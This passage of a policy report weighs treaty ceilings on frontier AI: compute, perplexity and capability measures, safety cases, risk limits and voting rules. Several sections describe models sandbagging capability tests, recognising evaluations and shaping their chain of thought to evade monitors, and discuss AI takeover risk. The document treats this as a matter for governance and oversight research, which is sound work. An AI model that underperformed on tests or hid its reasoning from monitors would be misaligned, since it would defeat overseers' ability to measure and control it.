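Larsen and colleagues raise the possibility that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the average rate would be misleading, and that system could probably build smarter ones despite the cap. They still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would slow progress and companies could add other limits later.

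### Capability tests

Tests of the finished model reflect what post-training adds, and they can measure dangerous skills directly. For a general ceiling, the leading candidate is a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses item response theory to put each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Results on any subset of the benchmarks give an estimate of a model's ability, so inspectors could add harder tests as models master the old ones.

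The index and pretraining loss have not moved together. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was barely changing at the time. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but the index did not start rising correspondingly faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

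If that is right, a capability ceiling also has to specify how much compute testers may use on each question. For example, Anthropic compared Claude in its best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one, so the scores are not strictly comparable. On the scale used in that comparison, the best released Claude model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November. A ceiling of 180 that applied only at release would not have blocked any model Anthropic sells, and the company could have kept using the stronger model for research.

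Capability tests also come late, because reliable scores require a model that already exists. Inspectors can check compute before and during a training run, and loss during pretraining. By the time they can reliably test capability, the developer has the weights, and the ceiling can only restrict what the developer does with them. Pachocki's warning about untested abilities also applies here, since a composite of today's benchmarks measures only what someone thought to include.

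Companies now want high benchmark scores, and some train on material close to the benchmarks to get them. Under a cap, a company near the limit would want low scores. It could train a model to fail the kinds of questions in the index while keeping the skills that customers pay for. Kaplan's argument that low scores damage the product is stronger for tests that resemble real work than for academic puzzles.

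The model itself might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, and could tell a test from ordinary use, it could answer badly in tests and well elsewhere, possibly without its developer knowing. Fable 5.2's ability to recognise tests therefore matters for measuring capability as well as for the alignment audit. Further training of the kind that Larsen and colleagues propose for auditors could bring out some hidden skills, but nobody could be sure that it had found them all.

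Outside checking requires deep access to unreleased models, and what outsiders learn may not reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Treaty inspectors from a rival state would want that kind of evidence, and the company's government would have even stronger reasons to withhold it.

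### Limits on research

Limits on models also let better algorithms build up unused, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If a company broke the agreement, or the parties raised the ceiling too far at once, capability could jump to nearly what it would have been without the ceiling. Limiting the research itself reduces this build-up.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. The cap covers experimenting on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and running AI systems that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts fully toward the cap. In their example of a company today, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence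 explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough alone, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers some support for limiting R&D compute. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to under half. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If R&D's share of compute fell from 64% to 15%, with total compute and labour unchanged, the formula implies that software would progress at a little over half its previous speed. The slowdown might be greater, because AI systems supply part of the labour and they need compute too.

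If a treaty caps research at 15% of a company's compute, the amount allowed still grows with the company's total. A company that started at 64% could return to its original amount of research compute by expanding its total a little more than fourfold. A treaty would therefore need either a falling percentage or a fixed amount. The cap also limits how fast capability grows rather than the level it can reach, so a developer that found an unusually good algorithm within its 15% could still train a model more capable than anyone had planned for.

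Larsen and Dean propose "verified compute allocation disclosures" to make the cap checkable. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long, and with what model and data. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the disclosure. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute, so that readers could judge whether the company had labelled them honestly.

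Labelling is the weak point, because no clear line separates capabilities research from safety research. A company could also run experiments on chips outside its declared total. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the web version of the proposal, concedes in its supplements that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argues there that further measures could hold the error to about 6% even against determined cheating. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that declared 15% might really be using 21%.

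The alternative is to limit which models may do AI research. Under a deployment lag, companies could use only models that are at least some months old, or no more capable than the ones they had that long ago. Amodei's waiting period is a version of this. Under a freeze, they could not use any model above a fixed capability level for research, however long they waited. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges compute caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. Its ideal policy combines the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits.

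A lag is simple to state but hard to verify, because an outsider can't see which model an engineer consulted. Auditors would need the same logs of internal use that the compute disclosures require. A freeze also depends on capability tests, because somebody has to decide which models exceed the level.

### Using several measures together

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Ways to evade it | What outsiders need |
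|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they finish | Better algorithms, distillation, run-time compute | Undeclared chips; leaving out stages of training | Chip records and site visits |
| Perplexity | Better pretraining, including better algorithms | Reinforcement learning, run-time compute | Harmless changes that raise the loss | The base model and a secret shared text |
| Capability tests | The finished model, including post-training | Abilities nobody tests; the period before the model exists | Sandbagging; weak test settings | Full access to internal models |
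| Share of compute for capabilities research | The pace of research, including unused algorithms | Growth in total compute; lucky discoveries | Mislabelled projects; outside chips | Complete, audited logs |
| Age of models used for research | AI speeding up its own development | Progress by people and older models | Hidden internal use | Logs of internal use |

Because the gaps differ, a developer who evades one limit may exceed another. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, takes a small base model and trains it with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model stays under the limits on compute and perplexity, but its capability score rises. If the company then trains the model to fail the tests, inspectors would see in the logs that a large amount of reinforcement learning had produced almost no improvement, and would have a reason to look closer.

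Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding a composite capability index, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved in it. Pachocki's proposal also refers to perplexity "and other measurements", so the two differ mainly over which measures should be central.

Using several measures gives more protection when their errors are independent. If three measures each miss 30% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, only 2.7% of dangerous models will get past all three. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could lower its score on every capability benchmark at once, so adding a second benchmark index would help much less than adding a different kind of measure, such as a record of compute.

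Extra measures also stop more harmless models. If each of the three wrongly stops 10% of them, again independently, and crossing any one limit halts a project, then 27% of harmless projects would halt. The parties could avoid this by halting only projects that cross all three limits, but then a developer would only have to evade the easiest one. A weighted score would fall in between, and each government would argue for the weights that suited its own companies.

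The main drawback of using five measures is that the ceiling becomes less clear. Under a single FLOP limit, two governments can argue about whether a company crossed it, but they agree on what crossing it means. With five measures, they can also disagree about which text to use for perplexity, which benchmarks belong in the index, what counts as safety research, and what to do when the loss is above its limit and the index is below its own. Each of these choices needs an expert body and gives a party that wants to delay or defect a technical reason to do so. A treaty could reduce the problem by using one measure to decide whether the ceiling has been crossed and the others only to trigger an inspection. For now, only compute is precise enough to be the deciding measure, although the parties would have to keep lowering the compute limit.

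## What would have to be shown before a ceiling rises?

A compute count can show that a developer has reached the ceiling, but not whether going higher would be safe. Proposals therefore require a safety case for a particular system, a scientific milestone that would make all systems of that strength easier to judge, or an estimate that the risk is below an agreed limit.

### What each condition can justify

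A safety case is suited to approving a single system, such as Heron, because its evidence covers only that system and how its developer runs it.

A milestone is a suitable condition for raising the ceiling for everyone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought. Once such a tool works on any company's models, there is one less reason to hold them all back. But a careless developer might use it badly or not at all, so the parties would still need safety cases for individual systems above the old ceiling. Pachocki's proposal includes both conditions and, as Stanciuc reports, would also have companies agree on shared testing methods and examine one another's safety claims.

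A milestone can also help people who disagree about the future sign the same treaty. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says some of the dispute about slowing down comes from different predictions of how much AI will speed up its own development. It suggests that concrete thresholds could let the two sides compromise. The same reasoning applies to lifting a restriction. If one government expects better monitoring within a year and another expects it to take twenty, both could accept a ceiling that rises when the monitoring arrives.

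A numerical risk limit suits permission that lasts only while conditions hold. Assessors estimate the danger from a company's work over a coming period, and the company has to change something if the estimate exceeds the limit. The company could keep improving its models as long as the estimate stayed below the limit, so the limit could in principle replace the ceiling. Using the limit to raise the ceiling for every developer would be harder, because assessors would have to estimate the risk from developers who had not yet worked at the new level.

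### How reviewers build and attack a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A case starts with a claim that names the system, the setting and the harm. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it, and evidence supports each smaller claim. Independent reviewers look for flaws in the case, and someone with authority then decides whether it is good enough.

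Developers sometimes present evidence without arguing why it supports their safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the tests would have revealed such a risk if it existed.

In an unusually explicit safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its view, a model could do this only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence came from tests on stand-in tasks, which Google DeepMind also released. A case of this kind does not require proving that a model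 has good goals, which is harder.

Six outside reviewers then spent three months challenging the case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to confirm its own argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the review and recommends that reviewers work out how a model could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis.

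The reviewers' most damaging objection is to the argument, not the tests. A model with access to a critical system might not need to be good at hiding to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth. In each case, a single bad change got past ordinary checks. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as the threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeds it.

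Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. It also left unclear whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools and memory, and whether "internal" use meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

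The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, they dispute the comparison between overseeing a model and overseeing an employee. AI systems work faster, produce more than people can read and may all fail in the same way at once, while human supervisors get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine. In another, they argue that regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices always want evidence about how the organisation works, as well as product tests.

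Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. The company listed several objections to its own argument but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers take the strict view that nobody can accept that risk while such objections stand, though they say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than a fault specific to Google DeepMind. A treaty body would have to decide before the first application whether to reject a case with known gaps, pass it with conditions or send it back.

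One round of review took about four person-months, with little help from the developer. Six people working full time could do the same work in about three weeks. Closer contact with the developer would have let the reviewers return the case as soon as they saw what was missing. Careful review therefore doesn't have to take years, although a real application might go through several rounds.

### Evidence from before the model exists

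Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly come at the end of development and report only that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only one step in showing that it is safe. Safety engineers call cases that merely rubber-stamp a system "paper safety".

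A compute ceiling makes the problem worse because developers must apply before training. Their case has to rest largely on how they will train the model, what they will do if it turns out stronger than expected, and who can stop the run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

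The flexibility of safety cases makes them difficult to use between governments that don't trust each other. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning them into fixed standards, because the method works by letting each developer argue for safety in its own circumstances. This lets reviewers assess an unfamiliar design sensibly. But an American panel and a Chinese panel could read the same case and reach opposite conclusions without either making an obvious mistake. Agreeing in advance on the questions and the kinds of evidence would reduce such disagreements but not eliminate them.

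### A limit of 1% a month

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a numerical risk limit. Several outside assessors would get the same access to a frontier company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company. A company above the limit would have to reduce its risk but could choose how, for example by slowing down, spending more on monitoring, withdrawing a misbehaving model or switching to a less efficient design that is easier to understand.

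The weight given to each assessor could decide close cases. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.2%, which exceeds a 1% limit. If the most worried assessor counts for one fifth and the others for two fifths each, the average is 0.88% and the company may continue. The AI Futures Project expects the US and China to find it harder to agree on assessors than the US would alone, and the two countries would presumably have to bargain over the weights as well.

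The proposal's illustrative limit is a risk of AI takeover averaging about 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project derives it from example estimates. At full speed, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover. Regulation could reduce that to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, so a risk of 1% in each gives a total of

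1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The total risk depends heavily on how long the period lasts. If slowing down stretched it to 30 months, the same limit of 1% a month for each company would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each of the three companies would have to stay below 0.57% a month. Over ten years, about as long as Plan A's slowdown, three companies at 1% a month each would have a 97% chance of causing a takeover between them. The AI Futures Project designed the 1% limit for the US acting alone under pressure from China. An international version would need a much lower limit, or a cap on total risk as well as on the monthly rate.

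The AI Futures Project calls the 1% threshold enormously high even for its original purpose. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity instead of the loss of an aircraft. The AI Futures Project defends the threshold on the grounds that companies may find even 1% extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast. Aviation engineers can also draw on the failure rates of parts and a long record of flights, whereas assessors have no record of AI takeovers against which to check their estimates.

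The proposal acknowledges that it needs competent assessors who produce accurate numbers, and that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A billion deaths would be unmistakable but would come too late for governments to act. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, is vaguer.

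Monthly estimates also tend to leave out slower effects, such as a competitor stealing a model, and they give companies little reason to fund safety research whose benefits are years away. A government official could misuse the scheme to punish a company through a judgement that nobody can prove is biased, whereas a compute limit applies equally to all companies and a breach is easier to see. According to the proposal, companies are also likely to press assessors for favourable results.

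The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk limit the best regime. Under it, companies could advance when they had a strong safety case, and would have to slow down most when the danger was greatest. A fixed limit on research compute does roughly the opposite, causing most of the delay while models are still fairly weak.

### How often would reviewers pass an unsafe system?

Reviewers will sometimes be wrong under any of these conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the systems applying for a certificate are unsafe, and that reviewers pass 30% of the unsafe systems and 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 200 unsafe systems and 720 of the 800 safe ones would pass, so about 8% of the 780 certified systems would be unsafe.

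If applicants may try up to three times and each review is independent, an unsafe system's chance of passing at least once rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Nearly every safe system now passes, but most of those would have passed the first time. About 14% of certified systems are then unsafe.

| Change to the example | Certified systems that are unsafe | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
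| No change | 8% | 10% |
| Up to three independent attempts | 14% | 0.1% |
| Half of all applicants are unsafe | 25% | 10% |
| Reviewers pass 60% of unsafe systems | 14% | 10% |
| Every system must pass two independent reviews | 3% | 19% |

The effect of repeated attempts depends on whether the reviews are independent. If the reviewers would make the same mistake every time, further applications leave the share at 8%. A developer that repairs its model after a rejection could lower the share, while one that learns only how to satisfy the panel could raise it above 14%. A treaty body could therefore require applicants to show what they have changed before they reapply. Double review also depends on independence, because a second panel that relies on the same tests as the first will miss the same flaws.

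Nobody knows what the 20% and 30% figures would actually be for frontier AI. To estimate how often its reviewers pass unsafe systems, a treaty body could give them models that a separate team had deliberately made unsafe. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Raising the ceiling for everyone has higher stakes because one wrong decision lets every developer build more capable systems. If each of five successive rises has a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, reviewers would have to limit the chance for each rise to about 1%.

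The 23% figure assumes that the errors are unrelated. If all five decisions relied on one flawed method and were right or wrong together, the chance of any error would be only 5%, but an error would affect all five. The figure also assumes that later rises are no harder to judge than the first, which is probably too optimistic given how the main method of monitoring models has performed in 2026.

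### What present methods can support

Developers rely heavily on the chain of thought to learn what a reasoning model is trying to do. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that training teaches such a model to treat its reasoning as private and free from penalty, so it has little reason to disguise that reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that evaluations could overestimate the safety of a model that can change its reasoning when observed.

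By September, OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning out.

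OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes in November. The researchers used two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers call both stand-ins imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

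Monitorability is a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, and it declines as perplexity falls. A developer that wanted to cross a ceiling based on perplexity would therefore have weaker evidence from monitoring than it had for its previous model. This makes Pachocki's milestone sensible, because a successor to these monitors would replace the evidence being lost. In *An Alien Mind*, he suggests combining written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity.

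Outsiders could partly check whether developers had reached such a milestone. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code for the metric, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A treaty body could run these tests on any company's models and require a minimum score. But it would have to set that minimum itself, and tests designed for written reasoning might not suit a later monitoring method that reads a network's internal activity.

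A developer can also damage this evidence by accident. OpenAI has investigated the effects of mistakenly grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which might have taught the models to write what the graders wanted to see. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, outside researchers mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. To learn about such a mistake, treaty reviewers would need to see training records as well as test scores.

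Other evidence is weaker when a model recognises tests, as Fable 5.2 often did in Kaplan's audit. If unsafe models behave well whenever they notice a test, reviewers will pass more of them. In the invented example, raising the share of unsafe models that pass from 30% to 60% has about the same effect as giving every applicant three attempts.

Google DeepMind's safety case depended partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro having too little situational awareness to be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers want situational awareness in their products and are working to increase it, which would remove one of the grounds for such a case. The same paper recommends that a safety case state which observed behaviours would invalidate it. A treaty certificate could include the same condition and lapse if a model showed an ability that the case had assumed it lacked.

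Test results can also depend on details unrelated to safety. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can significantly change a system's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 statement that evaluations couldn't serve as certification still looks right. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes.

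Public bodies are also short of expertise. The Institute for Progress says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the risks of automated AI research. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

### Could anyone show that going higher is safe?

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find a method soon. If that is right, a ceiling designed to rise through certification will either never rise, which in practice is a halt, or rise on weak evidence. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute that companies use for research, or delay their use of new models, since neither requires anyone to certify a system as safe.

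Pachocki concedes much of this. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. This is close to circular, because developers would need stronger AI to produce the evidence that would permit it.

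The best reply is to ask for less evidence at each step. For a small step above the ceiling, reviewers can ask whether safeguards would contain the model even if its goals were bad, as Plan A does up to about the level of top human experts. They can test containment more directly than a model's goals, and developers could then use the permitted model to study the next step. Pachocki also wants safety cases built up step by step, and he points out that safety methods have often depended on progress in capability. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depended on the development of reasoning models.

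A ceiling is also useful while nobody can pass the test, because it allows more time for safety research. Carlsmith argues that the time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment research. The Institute for Progress suggests that companies reaching a threshold could move staff and compute from risky research into safety work, which might produce the missing evidence sooner. Carlsmith adds that if governments can't keep a halt fully effective for long, they could soon face urgent decisions about what to approve. They would then have to rely on whatever test they had prepared.

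This reply is convincing only while safeguards can contain the models. Developers will find containment harder to demonstrate as the models' written reasoning becomes less informative. For superintelligence, Plan A itself requires very high confidence in alignment. Drafters could probably write a usable test today for a small first step above the present frontier. For later steps, they could state what a developer must demonstrate but could not yet specify a method for doing so.

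## Who would move the ceilings, and could a rise be undone?

Once reviewers find that developers have met the standard for a higher ceiling, someone still has to raise it. The treaty could leave that decision to a vote of the parties, to a technical body, or to the US and China, each with a veto. It could also set a schedule in advance. The rule has to work even when nobody acts, because a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable systems as algorithms improve.

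### Who decides in the drafts

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical body moves the ceilings, but either the US or China can veto its changes. Other states may join the governing council later, and each would also get a veto. The body's director-general can act alone to change the compute thresholds when "inaction poses a security risk", but such a change lapses after 30 days unless the whole council approves it.

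This emergency power causes problems whether the director-general lowers the ceiling or raises it. Suppose a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient, and the director-general cuts the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. A government that preferred the old ceiling could bring it back a month later just by withholding its approval. The clause also allows the director-general to raise the ceiling. During a 30-day rise, the company behind Heron, with its 10²⁰ operations a second, could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 260 times the draft's ceiling, and it would still have the model after the rise expired.

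The director-general also depends on the governments. The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Its members also pay the regular budget. While the council has only two members, a director-general who wants a second term has to satisfy both Washington and Beijing. That makes it hard for one government to control the office, but it also discourages the director-general from lowering a ceiling that either government wants to keep.

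The treaty published with If Anyone Builds It lets as few as six of fifteen council members raise the compute ceiling, but makes its ban on superintelligence much harder to lift, because that would take an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering the amendment, and the council must then recommend it. It then passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days. A single small state could therefore keep the ban in force while the council raised the compute ceiling that supports it.

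In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the US and China raise a capability ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Other countries take part as observers with almost no vote. In return, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. An advantage of this arrangement is that only two governments have to agree. But a country with more chips can still gain more from each rise, because it can run many more copies of the newly permitted models.

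### Changing a number without a new ratification

An amendment to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification can take years, so some treaties have a faster procedure for changing the numbers in them. The best-known is in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as CFCs.

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment needs the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. Once adopted,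 it binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

In December 1995, for example, the parties changed a figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The change did not need ratification, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that it took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996.

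The change took at least 14 months, including six months' notice before the meeting and eight months after it. That is quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI. If training efficiency triples each year, a compute ceiling would loosen about 3.6-fold in 14 months. A treaty on AI could copy the voting rule but would need a faster timetable.

The parties can use this procedure to adjust the number for a chemical already on the list, but adding a new chemical takes an ordinary amendment. Under the same rule, an AI treaty body could lower a ceiling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP by adjustment, but a new limit on perplexity or research compute would need new approval from national parliaments. Drafters who expect compute to become a worse measure could avoid this by listing several measures from the start, even if some have no number yet.

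Maritime treaties use another method, called tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Under the 1974 Safety of Life at Sea convention, two thirds of the governments present and voting in an enlarged committee can adopt most technical amendments. An amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year that the committee chooses. It fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if governments with half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage object. Otherwise it takes effect six months after acceptance, except in states that objected.

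That exception makes the method a poor fit for an AI ceiling. A state that objected to a cut could keep training at the old level, and it would probably be the state the others most wanted to restrain. A state that objected to a rise could hold back only its own companies. The 90-day rule in If Anyone Builds It avoids the exception by letting one objection block an amendment for everyone, but this makes the treaty almost impossible to amend.

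### Easier to lower than to raise

The Montreal Protocol once made it harder to cancel a scheduled cut than to adopt a new one. Its original text scheduled a cut in CFCs to half their 1986 level, which would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Ordinary adjustments, including further cuts, also needed two thirds of the parties, but those parties had to represent only half of consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore save the scheduled cut, while blocking a new one took more than half.

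A treaty on AI has a stronger reason to treat raising and lowering the ceiling differently. If a technical body lowers it by mistake, companies lose some time, and the parties can restore the old limit. A mistaken increase may let companies train models that nobody can reliably remove from the world. Lowering a FLOP limit is also often just a way to keep the cap on capability where it was, since improved methods get more capability from the same amount of compute.

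Under a rule that needs everyone's consent, a government that wants stronger models can raise the ceiling in practice by vetoing cuts while algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year and the government blocks every cut for two years, the ceiling in practice becomes nine times higher. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent this by also restricting research on algorithms, but the veto would still matter if that research continued in secret.

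The parties could instead let the ceiling fall by formula, in step with measured gains in efficiency. The formula would need frequent correction. If it assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, when the true figure was four, the ceiling would fall 2.8-fold in a year while efficiency rose eightfold. The effective compute allowed under the ceiling would therefore still grow 2.8-fold.

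A reasonable rule would make the ceiling easier to lower than to raise. The technical body could cut the ceiling at once, and the cut would stand unless the US and China both voted to reverse it. A rise would need the technical body's recommendation, the consent of the US and China, a majority of the other parties and a six-month wait. During the wait, outside experts could look for flaws in the evidence, and inspectors could prepare to check larger training runs. None of the drafts contains this rule, though the 2023 forum outline comes close. Its thresholds rise on a schedule, but an expert board can quickly lower them.

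The obvious objection is that governments would foresee that a ceiling is easy to lower and hard to raise, so they might insist on a very high one at the start or refuse to give a technical body the power to cut it. A director-general could also misjudge the data, or cut the ceiling just as one country's company was about to finish a large training run. The treaty could largely meet these objections by letting the technical body act alone only to offset measured gains in efficiency, and requiring a vote for any deeper cut.

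The treaty would also need a rule for training runs in progress when a ceiling is lowered. If companies could finish them, a rumour of a cut would push companies to start their largest runs immediately. Requiring companies to stop could waste months of work, but it seems safer, perhaps with compensation, because it would not reward rushing.

### When one country gains most

Voting rules matter most when raising the ceiling would benefit some countries more than others. Forethought's critique of Plan A puts countries' shares of compute before the deal at 80% for the US, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Suppose an American company is the only one ready to train above the ceiling, and the US government wants it to go ahead.

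| Rule | To raise the ceiling, the US needs | To block a cut, the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of a fifteen-member council | Eight votes, if everyone attends | Eight votes, if everyone attends |
| Two thirds of parties, with half the world's compute | Two thirds of the parties | Only its own refusal |
| Two thirds of parties and a majority of each bloc, with the US and China as one bloc | China and about two thirds of the other states | Only its own refusal |
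| Consent of the US and China | China | Only its own refusal |
| Technical body alone | A favourable decision | A favourable decision |
| Rising schedule, with experts who can cut | To wait | To persuade the experts |
| Unequal rule described above | A recommendation, China, most other states and six months | China's vote to reverse the cut |

Weighting votes by compute would be the worst choice. The ozone treaty could weight votes by consumption because many countries used CFCs, but most AI chips belong to one country, which could then block any cut alone. The ozone treaty's parties dropped the weighting in 1990. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* removed the requirement that countries voting in favor account for half of total consumption, and instead required a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the other countries present. Developing countries could then block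 a decision as a group, however little they consumed.

A simple majority vote has a different weakness: the US could offer small states access to its new model in return for their votes. China would then have to accept a rise that strengthened its main rival, or leave the treaty. Requiring both countries to consent would protect China from this, but China could then demand something in return for its agreement, perhaps chips, or hold out until its own companies caught up. The ceiling would then rise at the pace of whichever country was behind. The delay might be good for safety, even though it wouldn't be based on the safety evidence.

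Plan A is meant to reduce the problem by spreading the gains from a rise more evenly. According to the AI Futures Project, the plan would let dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. A government has less reason to fight over a vote if its own companies can train equally strong models. But the plan has to survive its first years, when the American lead is largest, before this can help.

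### Building the decision into the chips

After a vote, someone has to enforce the new limit on the chips. In one design, each chip runs only while it has a valid licence, which is a digital message that sets how long or how much the chip may compute. The licence is signed with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before it continues. The holder of the key can raise the ceiling by signing licences with larger allowances, or lower it by letting old licences expire and signing new ones with smaller allowances.

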